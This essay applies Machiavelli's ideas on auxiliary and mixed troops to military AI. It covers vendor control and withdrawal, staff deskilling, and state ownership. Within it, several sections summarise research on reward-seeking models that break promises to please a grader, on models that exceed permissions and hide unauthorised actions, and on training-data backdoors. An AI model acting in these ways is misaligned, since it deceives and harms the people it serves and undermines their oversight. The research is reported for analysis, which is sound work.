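Being trained by a foreigner doesn't by itself make troops foreign. The militia still belonged to Florence when the Spaniard Miguel de Corella commanded it. A model is a harder case, because the militiamen had farms, families and opinions before he took command, while a model gets nearly all its dispositions from training.

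### Competence as the danger

Machiavelli's remark that valour is the danger in auxiliaries applies easily to AI. A weak model that a foreign vendor controls can only disappoint its client, but a strong one could do a lot of damage on somebody else's instructions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at only $168.

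In the earlier formula for lent troops, q × (1 − b), a more capable model raises q, the chance of winning. It may also raise b, the chance of betrayal, because a model that can break into a well-defended network could perhaps evade the client's monitoring and containment. Whether it would try depends on who directs it and how training has shaped its behavior.

### Betrayal on orders

Machiavelli wrote that auxiliaries sometimes betray their host because their own ruler orders them to. With AI, the orders could come from the vendor or from the government that has power over the vendor.

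A vendor that hosts a model could withdraw it, or quietly make it worse at certain tasks. It could pass on what the client's requests reveal about its military plans. If the model controlled weapons or networks, the vendor could even turn it against the client. Only withdrawal has a clear precedent. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and Elon Musk used a supplier's control in a similar way when he refused to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea. Both are closer to Louis XII's recall of his cavalry from Borgia than to the seizure of Rhegium.

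Vendors have a strong commercial reason not to go further, because a company that turned on one army would struggle to sell to another. But a government in a serious dispute with a foreign client might accept some damage to its own companies, and it could order them to keep the interference secret. The client might then notice only that the model had become less useful.

If the client holds the weights, neither the vendor nor its government can send the model new orders. Either could still have had hidden behaviour built into it before delivery, so the client's safety would depend on how well it could examine the model.

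### Betrayal without orders

The legions at Capua planned to take the city against Rome's wishes. A model could likewise come out of training with aims that neither the vendor nor the client chose. Researchers have found good evidence of something like this, though in tests that have little to do with weapons.

Vendors train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The vendor wants the grader to reward good work, but the grader can only score what it can check. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour will be the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

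Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted, but never how a model should respond.

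Both copies then faced the same coding task. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

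A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have broken the promise more often when the leadership wanted the task finished, producing a negative gap, while one that ignored both the leadership and the grader would have produced a gap near zero. The late version mostly followed the grader, but it still kept its promise in 13 per cent of the runs in which the grader supposedly rewarded breaking it. Copies of one model therefore share tendencies but don't always do the same thing.

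Højmark and colleagues got a similar result in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. They also ran many tests on trivial points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, with the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law set against one another in pairs. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the results for pairs without the grader changed much less. The later versions had therefore probably not just become more responsive to anything they read.

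Nobody at OpenAI wanted o3 to break promises for a better score, and no customer asked for it. But o3's behavior was not much like the ambition of the soldiers at Capua, who wanted a rich city for themselves. In war, the likelier danger is that a model would produce whatever looked like success. If an army judged the model by the number of targets it found, it might find too many, much as a hired captain might care more about having enough horses on inspection day than about the battle.

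Vendors try to correct such tendencies with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) writes that this training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

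Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during hacking tests. A mistake in setting up the test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Claude models seem to have pursued their assignments too far rather than turned against the people who gave them, but a commander would still have a problem with soldiers who did unauthorized harm to complete a mission.

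Some corrections do carry over beyond the setting in which they were developed, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considered most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones.

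These experiments don't measure how often an armed system would misbehave. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they were not products that an army would receive. The tests were mostly short coding tasks, the versions came from a single training run, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The Claude models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. No experiment involved a weapon, a military operator or the checks that an armed force makes before it fires, and none showed a model turning on the army that used it. But the results do make it unsafe to infer a model's behavior from its vendor's intentions. Capua would have made the same kind of mistake by trusting Rome's intentions.

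### Objections to the comparison

Auxiliaries, strictly defined, are paid by the ruler who sends them, but this is a weak reason to exclude an AI that the client pays for. The French army outside Pisa was mostly in Florentine pay and still took its orders from the king's general. Machiavelli, or at least his English translator, is also inconsistent about pay. The chapter *Of the dangers incurred by princes or republics* defines auxiliaries as troops paid by their sender, but later warns rulers against "hired auxiliaries".

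A better objection is that a domestic vendor is subject to its client's law and, unlike auxiliaries, has no other ruler behind it. If it misbehaves, the government can sue it, prosecute its managers or pass a new law. Nobody at Rhegium could do that to the legion. But the law is slow and also limits the government. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was still in the courts nine months later, and one judge had found that the government acted unlawfully. A court can order a company to deliver a model, but it would have much more trouble making the company's engineers build a good one. A domestic vendor is therefore better understood as a powerful subject, who can cause a ruler plenty of trouble but is usually easier to control than another ruler's army.

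Vendors also have no soldiers to occupy territory. The legion at Rhegium and Orhan's men at Gallipoli could keep those places because they were inside them. If a vendor withdrew its model, the client would have the same territory as before but one less means of defending it. A vendor acting alone therefore could not bring about the worst outcome Machiavelli described, though withdrawing at the wrong moment could still lose the client a war.

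The strongest practical difference is that a client that controls the hardware can switch a machine off. Machiavelli tells of Hiero of Syracuse, who took command of a mercenary army, decided he could neither keep the soldiers nor dismiss them, and had them all killed. Shutting down a server is much easier, and it also deals with Kantakouzenos's problem of troops who would not leave.

But the client has to notice the problem in time, as Rome did at Capua, and be able to manage without the system. Hiero went on to fight with his own soldiers. A client with no such fallback may keep running a suspect model because going without it would be worse. If the model is hosted, the client can cut its own connection to the vendor's machines, which would stop the model from acting on the client's networks unless it had already left something behind on them.

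### A state that buys from abroad

Most of these objections lose their force when the vendor is foreign. The client's laws may not reach a company whose managers, engineers and machines are all in another country. The company has no army, but its government does, and the client can't switch off hardware abroad. Only the weakest objection, that the client pays, applies equally to foreign and domestic vendors.

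The vendor's government can also interrupt the service when it has no quarrel with the client, as the US government did in June 2026. The comparison with auxiliaries therefore fits a foreign client best, because another ruler with other concerns has power over its AI force.

The risk depends on whether the client wants to defend itself or attack. In the *Discourses*, Machiavelli warns that a ruler who calls in auxiliaries to attack others is trying to gain something he can't hold, because the helper is the one most likely to take it from him. A vendor's government can't seize a conquest by withdrawing a model, but it may be willing to support a client's defence and not an attack. Ukraine faced a similar limit from a private company when it wanted Starlink to work near Sevastopol.

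A friendly government behind the vendor can also protect the buyer. If a vendor sabotaged an ally's system or failed to fix a dangerous fault, the vendor's government could investigate and compel it to act, as the consul could deal with Rome's legions at Capua. That protection lasts only while the two governments want the same thing, as Julius II and Ferdinand did while the French were in Italy.

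A client could avoid foreign control by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but it might have to accept a weaker one. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks. Later tests showed a smaller gap, but AISI cautioned that these results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

Machiavelli would have accepted the weaker model. He wrote that a wise prince would rather lose with his own forces than win with someone else's, because he did not count the second as a real victory. Some invented numbers suggest that this is too strict. Suppose a state wins a war 70 per cent of the time with the best foreign model, 60 per cent of the time with an older model that it runs itself, and only 20 per cent of the time if the foreign model is withdrawn after the war has started. If w is the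 chance of withdrawal, the foreign model gives the state a chance of winning of

0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.2 × w

This is better than 60 per cent as long as w is below 20 per cent. A state might reasonably put w at 2 per cent in a war the vendor's government supports and at 50 per cent in a war that government opposes. The state could rent the foreign model for the first war but would need its own for the second, and it may not know in advance which kind it will have to fight.

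## What happens when an army mixes its own soldiers with borrowed AI?

Armed forces mostly keep their own officers and give them a company's models to work with. In Machiavelli's terms, that makes them mixed armies, which he ranked above hired or lent troops but below a state's own. His main example was the French army, which came to depend on its hired infantry. A staff that works with AI could become dependent on it in the same way.

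### The French and the Swiss

Charles VII, who drove the English out of France, decided that the kingdom needed its own forces and organised cavalry and infantry. His son Louis XI abolished the infantry and hired Swiss instead. In chapter XIII of *The Prince*, Machiavelli calls this a mistake that later kings repeated. The change left France without its own foot soldiers and raised the reputation of the Swiss. The cavalry were still French, but they had grown so used to fighting beside the Swiss that they no longer seemed able to win without them. France therefore could not beat the Swiss, and it did badly against other enemies without their help.

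These horsemen were the king's own troops by the five tests, and they became dependent only because they always fought alongside somebody else's infantry.

To judge by the wars of his own time, Machiavelli exaggerated France's dependence on the Swiss. The French won at Ravenna in 1512, when the Swiss were on the pope's side. They had German mercenaries on foot, so they could do without the Swiss but perhaps not without hired infantry. Louis XII also had some infantry from his own kingdom, such as the Gascons who deserted outside Pisa. And Louis XI had a military reason for disbanding his father's infantry, who were part-time archers practising on feast days, much like the Florentine militia. They had done badly at Guinegate in 1479, shortly before he disbanded them. Machiavelli thought France would have been unconquerable if its kings had kept up Charles's system, but the archers' performance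 at Guinegate is a reason to doubt it.

Machiavelli doesn't explain why a mixed army is better than a wholly hired one. Presumably it is because part of the army will still obey the state if the rest leaves. How much that helps depends on what the remaining part can do alone. David could refuse Saul's armour because he had a sling and knew how to use it, but a French king would have had to raise and train an infantry before he could send the Swiss home.

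### Officers with a supplied model

The military had been using Claude on classified networks when the Pentagon began to remove it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarised information and had no connection to weapons. The military's own people read the summaries and acted on them.

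Even so, a small staff can come to rely on such tools for a great deal of work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff.

Some commanders now insist on AI. One US official told Vincent that the official's team must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn. The rule should make them better at using AI, but it also means they never hand in work done entirely without it.

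A staff like this could become dependent in two ways. Its people may lose the ability to do the work without AI, and then they will need it from one vendor or another. Or the army may have built so much around one vendor's model that replacing it is slow and expensive. Competition between vendors helps reduce the cost of replacement but doesn't restore lost skill.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from doctors who examine the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI tools that point out possible growths during a colonoscopy. From then on, doctors used AI or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three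 months before the tools arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the tools arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

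The study was not a controlled experiment, though, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections to it. The patients examined before differed from those examined after. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which, according to the paper, is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

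Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The later group included more men, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The missing inspection times are a bigger problem, because a doctor who hurries will find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

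*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from Norway, where 13 doctors each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
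| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Rate without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 27.2% |

The small fall in Norway could easily have been due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. After they lost it, their rate was not significantly different from where it had started, after adjusting for differences between patients. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review that found the same temporary improvement in several studies of generative AI. In some of them, people did worse after losing access.

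Both colonoscopy studies could be right. The Norwegian measure excludes growths smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish doctors detected as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have been missing mainly small ones. They were also still using AI on other days, and may have paid less attention on the days without it. But this is weak evidence for a general rule. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

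Pilots are probably a better guide to what might happen to staff officers. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, aviation research shows that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but makes them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Staff officers do a lot of that kind of thinking and very little manual work.

Nobody seems to have measured whether soldiers lose skills after using AI. Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers trust it too much. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets over-relied on the algorithm less often than 702 members of the public of similar age and education did in an identical experiment.

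That is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers doing a short survey for a little course credit and hadn't spent years with a system that was usually right. The paper cites earlier research that found people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. Better models could make officers less careful about checking them, just as the Swiss were more of a danger to the French cavalry because they won so often.

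An army can also lose an ability even if nobody in it becomes less skilled. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 analysts can check 1,000 reports a day by hand. With a model, 20 analysts can check as many, so the army reassigns the other 80. If the vendor withdraws the model, the remaining 20 can check only 200 reports a day. If they have also lost a fifth of their skill, roughly the proportion by which detection fell in Poland, they can check 160. Most of the loss comes from reassigning the 80, and the army can bring them back only if they are still in uniform and remember the work. Louis XI did something similar when he disbanded his infantry.

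### Replacing Claude

In 2026, the Pentagon found out how hard it is to replace a model when a dispute with Anthropic over the limits on Claude's use led it to order the model's removal. Before the order, a senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) expected Claude to be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to take out one model and install another. It was harder to replace what people had built around Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes prompts and automated workflows in Maven that relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, and developers expected to lose the agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Some staff had gone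 back to querying data by hand in Excel, while others were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still building workflows with it.

The new systems also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said this could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work only.

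The removal went faster than Saunders's estimate suggested. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month, about seven months after the order. Replacing the AI was a real burden, but it didn't prevent the Pentagon from switching.

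It is harder to tell whether the new models are as good. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and so had an interest in saying so. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but the people complaining then had put a lot of work into Claude. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. A comparison of the models on the same tasks would be better evidence than any of these opinions.

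Replacing a vendor was also unusually easy for the United States, because it could turn to three other large domestic ones. A state with one foreign supplier might find no other vendor willing or allowed to sell to it. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any vendor can fall behind its competitors.

Using several models makes an army less dependent on each vendor, but its staff may still be unable to work without AI. France made a similar switch when it fought at Ravenna with Germans instead of Swiss, but it still depended on hired infantry. The officials' return to Excel after a year or so of using Claude is slight evidence that some of the older skills had survived that long.

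### Aircraft, satellites and judgement

A defender of supplied AI could reply that armies have always depended on suppliers. Few states can build their own fighter aircraft or satellites, and those that can usually rely on private companies. Toh and Mullins say the US military has worked with private industry since the country's founding. During the Second World War, government planners dictated the terms, down to prices and wages. By the end of the 1970s, the government was increasingly leaving companies to develop technology and giving up its own capacity to build and maintain weapons.

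This is a good reply to worries about how hard replacement would be, since replacing an air force's main fighter would take much longer than seven months. It also makes loss of skill seem less new. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed in 2015, partly because the navy worried about losing satellite navigation. The US government owns the GPS satellites, so owning a system doesn't prevent people from forgetting how to work without it.

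But supplied judgement is harder to check than a supplied machine. An officer who has never flown can see that an aircraft has failed to take off, and the French cavalry could see whether the Swiss were winning. An officer who has stopped assessing intelligence may not be able to tell a bad assessment from a good one, because judging an assessment takes the same skill as making one. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors, unlike obvious breakdowns, often look plausible.

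This also makes changing suppliers riskier. People who work with a model for months learn which of its answers to double-check. Kahn told Scientific American that she worried about the early stages of the change, when people could be checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

The line between tools and judgement is blurred, since military systems were classifying targets long before language models. Distrusting such systems can be as deadly as trusting them too much. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it.

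## What would count as a state's own arms in military AI?

Machiavelli counted "subjects, citizens, or dependents" as a ruler's own troops. An American AI company would be part of America's own arms under the first two terms, because American citizens run it under American law. But the Pentagon clearly did not see Anthropic that way in 2026, and most of Prigozhin's men in Ukraine were also Russian citizens. "Dependents" is a more promising test, because a company would meet it if it owed its position to the state.

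Anthropic doesn't count as a state's own arms, since its Pentagon agreement was worth less than 1 per cent of its revenue. Arondite, a British defence software company with about 80 employees, comes closer because it would probably suffer badly if the armed forces stopped buying its software. The Royal Navy already uses that software. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite is also one of the first two winners of a £180 million scheme that makes the government an early customer for British AI start-ups.

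But dependents can outgrow the ruler who made them. The CIA's venture fund was an early investor in Palantir, which now owns the platform behind many American strikes. Arondite keeps the intellectual property it creates under the scheme and plans to open an office in Oslo, so it may one day become less dependent on Britain than Britain is on it. A company is a useful kind of dependent only while a break would harm it more than the state.

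### Contract, compulsion and ownership

A state can use a contract to control a company it doesn't own, as Britain tries to do with Palantir. A notice from the UK Ministry of Defence (2026) records a £240.6 million agreement for software that supports "live operational decision making". UK Defence Journal's *UK says military data remains sovereign under Palantir deal* reports a minister's assurance that the ministry controls the data system under Palantir's software and that any change to the data arrangements needs the ministry's explicit consent. Those terms protect British data, but the ministry still licenses the software and relies on Palantir to support it. UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) summarises a parliamentary committee's warning that reliance on a few American providers could leave plans for public services "at the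 mercy" of foreign actors.

Contracts can also cover a model's behaviour. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The military can check this by counting refusals, but it would have more trouble finding out what else changed when the vendor trained the model to refuse less. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes other contract papers, which show that the Pentagon expects AI companies to help decide how it uses their technology in war. The contract gives the Pentagon a say over the engineers' work, but the vendor still employs them.

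Legal compulsion is stronger, because the company can't walk away. The US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, note that the Act might have let it force Anthropic to alter its model as well as drop its contract terms. But a government can compel only companies within its reach, and its orders can hurt its allies. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's note to businesses, points out that when the US government made Anthropic turn off its newest models, Britain lost access to them without warning.

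A state that owns its AI doesn't have to persuade or order anyone. But an AI force has several parts, and a state that owns only some of them may be unable to operate the force without the others.

### The parts of ownership

A state that does not hold a model's weights can lose access to the system whenever the vendor or the vendor's government decides to cut it off. It may also lose access whenever communications fail. Defense One (2026) reports that the leading commercial models need a cloud connection, which makes them unreliable for troops in the field. A smaller model that runs on a vehicle's own computer avoids that problem.

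A state that has a model's weights can't use them without computing hardware. Claude could run on the Pentagon's classified networks only because Palantir and Amazon operated the platforms and cloud services under it, according to Fortune (2026). Defence Connect's *Sovereignty, security and the AI chip question* notes that the most powerful AI hardware comes from a few suppliers, most of them American. Buying chips leaves a state less dependent than renting a hosted model does, because a seller can't easily recall chips it has delivered. But the state depends on suppliers again when it needs spare parts or a bigger machine.

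A buyer who never saw a model's training data can't tell what the model may have picked up from it, and a model never trained on military data may do badly at military tasks. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes Asgard, a classified French supercomputer where engineers can train models on raw radar, sonar and video recordings that must not leave the secure network. Recordings from fog and rough seas should prepare a model for war better than clean samples would. The state has an advantage in this part of ownership because an outside vendor has no such recordings.

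Without skilled staff, a state has to ask the vendor what its own system is doing. Florence had a similar problem when it needed a foreign captain to command its militia. France's defence ministry has recruited about a hundred engineers for its AI agency, AMIAD, ahead of schedule. That is a good start, though the largest AI companies employ thousands of people.

The staff also have to be able to test, retrain and replace the model.

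- Without its own testing, a state has to take the vendor's word for how the model fails. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* considers this the main weakness in Britain's position. techUK is a trade body, and some of its members might sell such testing, but the argument is sound.
- If it can't retrain the model, the model stays as the vendor left it while the enemy changes his decoys. The Pentagon seems to have been in this position with Claude.
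- If it can't replace the model, the vendor can largely name its terms. France's arms procurement agency is revising its contract clauses to make suppliers build systems that accept AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

### Four routes

Governments have mostly chosen to own some parts of their military AI and rent others. France declared defence AI an essential security interest in June 2026. The announcement, Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), said that the ministry must control the dependencies it consents to, which is a more modest aim than having none.

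France also comes closest to buying a vendor's models and running them itself. In December 2025 it reached a three-year agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company, at an undisclosed price. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* says the models can run on the ministry's own premises, and TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* reports that Mistral promised to use only French systems. The work includes drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robot unit called Pendragon, according to Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026). The licence will determine whether France may retrain the models or keep them after the three years. Foreign companies are also involved. France ordered Asgard from Orange, a French company, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American one, and the Dutch company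 ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025.

A state can instead download an open-weight model and adapt it. Britain is paying Doubleword, the other winner of its start-up scheme, £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. The contract covers government in general, and its main aim is to halve the cost of running the models, not to build a British military model. The Pentagon had deployed dozens of open-weight models by March 2026, according to Sanders and Schneier. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no way to take the model back. A state that adapts an open-weight model is often relying on a foreign one, and many of the strongest are Chinese,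 which is awkward for a British or American army.

States that train their own military models have mostly kept to narrow tasks. Asgard is meant for tasks such as recognising targets in images and detecting drones by sound and radio. France's defence AI strategy had €130 million in the 2024 budget, and the government plans to double that by the end of its current military spending plan. This can pay for good specialised models, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a general model that could match the best commercial systems. India has been more ambitious with language models. Its government has committed about 9.9 billion rupees (roughly $110 million) to BharatGen, a family of models built by a group of public universities, but these are for civilian use. France and India both still buy foreign hardware.

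The last route is a national company under state control. France's Arcadia, a command system, involves Mistral along with Thales and Safran, two defence companies in which the French state owns shares. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Arcadia failed to win European funding because it seemed "too typically French", although the bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries. National control can therefore lose a state funding from its allies. China has more direct control over its arms industry. Reuters reported in 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned manufacturer, had shown a military vehicle that used AI from DeepSeek. But DeepSeek is a private company, so even here the state did not own the company that trained the model.

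| Route | Can someone withdraw it? | Can the state retrain it? | Does the state know the training data? | Who makes the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from a vendor | Not easily, though the licence may expire | If the licence allows it | Usually not | The vendor |
| Adapted open-weight model | No | Yes | Rarely in full | Another developer, if it chooses to publish |
| Model trained by the state | No | Yes | Yes, apart from anything taken from the web | The state |
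| National company under state control | Only against the state's wishes | Through the company | If the state insists | The company |

For a general model, only the third route would satisfy Machiavelli completely, and it is the one that few states can afford.

### A layer the state controls

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) suggest that a state may not need to own its models, because it could rent them from vendors and still keep decision sovereignty. They define this as control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, which version runs, when the system must refuse or consult someone more senior, what it records, and who gives final approval.

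One proposed design surrounds rented models with state-owned software. Suppose a headquarters wants to know which bridges an enemy brigade could use. The state's software labels each image and report with its source, sends the question to one or more commercial models, and converts the answers into a common format. If a model refuses or its answer looks doubtful, the software can try another. The state's rules determine when a person must review the result, and only an authorised officer can turn it into an order to strike. The system records which model and version produced each answer. If a vendor withdraws its model, the state connects a different one and keeps the rest of the system.

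Wei and Shu also suggest that anyone buying military AI ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. This is a useful question whether or not buyers adopt the design.

Nobody has shown that the design works. Wei and Shu call their argument conceptual and offer no measurements. They also keep secret how the underlying method works, so outsiders can't test it properly. The Pentagon's experience suggests that replacing a model may not be easy. In March 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he expected "minimal" disruption from replacing Claude because work with the other models was so similar, but the Pentagon then needed about seven months to replace it.

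Britain may soon provide better evidence. Arondite has a £3.1 million contract for software that will let the armed forces swap models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. But Arondite keeps its intellectual property, so it will own the layer that is supposed to free Britain from vendors. In Wei and Shu's design, the state would own that layer.

Carthage's citizen commanders couldn't stop their hired troops from revolting. AI models are safer than those troops when an officer must approve their output before it takes effect, but this safeguard still depends on staff skilled enough to recognise a bad answer.

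Whether a state's military AI counts as its own arms also depends on whether the state could turn to another supplier. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon has agreements to put AI from eight American technology companies on its classified networks. That gives the United States a good choice of suppliers. But an ally that rented hosted models from all eight could lose access to all of them through a single American export order.

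### The case for rebuilding government capacity

Toh and Mullins want the US government to recover skills it gave away. Officials expected competition between companies to produce better technology faster and more cheaply. But defence budgets shrank after the Cold War, the industry merged into a handful of dominant companies, and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins think the government is repeating this mistake with AI.

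They would begin with the data systems that models learn from and turn into intelligence. This seems the right place to start, because the military already produces much of the data, and a state that controls its data system can more easily change the model on top of it. They would also have the government develop and maintain other key parts of its AI, and keep buying commercial technology where that made sense.

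Toh and Mullins accept that the government would have to absorb "the inefficiencies and upfront costs" of building up expertise. Both could be large, because AI companies pay engineers far more than governments normally do, and a government team will spend its first years learning things that vendors already know. A minister who wants results before the next election has good reason to use a vendor instead. Florence's militia also took more than three years to help recover Pisa, and Florence did not face a Spanish army in the meantime.

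### Behaviour planted in training

Even a state that holds a model's weights may not know what the model will do. Someone who can slip material into the training data can make the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then do something else.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden behaviour, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, which would have made big models much harder to corrupt. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could plant a complicated military betrayal with so few documents, because the planted behaviour was harmless (the models produced nonsense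 when the trigger appeared) and the models were far smaller than the best commercial ones.

Owning the weights doesn't make such a trigger easy to find. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will see only normal behaviour. Retraining may not remove it either. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write flawed code when given a particular cue, and found that this behaviour could survive standard safety training.

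A general model that a state trains itself also carries this risk, because it learns from huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. A narrow model trained only on the navy's own sonar recordings is safer. For everything else, a state can use several unrelated models and require a person to approve any action, as Wei and Shu propose. These measures limit what the planted behaviour can do, but they don't find it.

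### Control against capability

It is hard to say how much worse a state's own model would be, since even the gaps between the best-known commercial models are uncertain. In March 2026, insiders told Axios that Anthropic's AI was "vastly better for warfare" than any other, and that its competitors might need months to come close (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The same month, Sanders and Schneier wrote that the best models were nearly interchangeable, because users preferred one company's best model to its rivals' only about six times in ten. Both claims could be true, since ordinary users don't judge models on military tasks such as planning air strikes. But the insiders were anonymous, and a comparison on military tasks would be better evidence than either claim.

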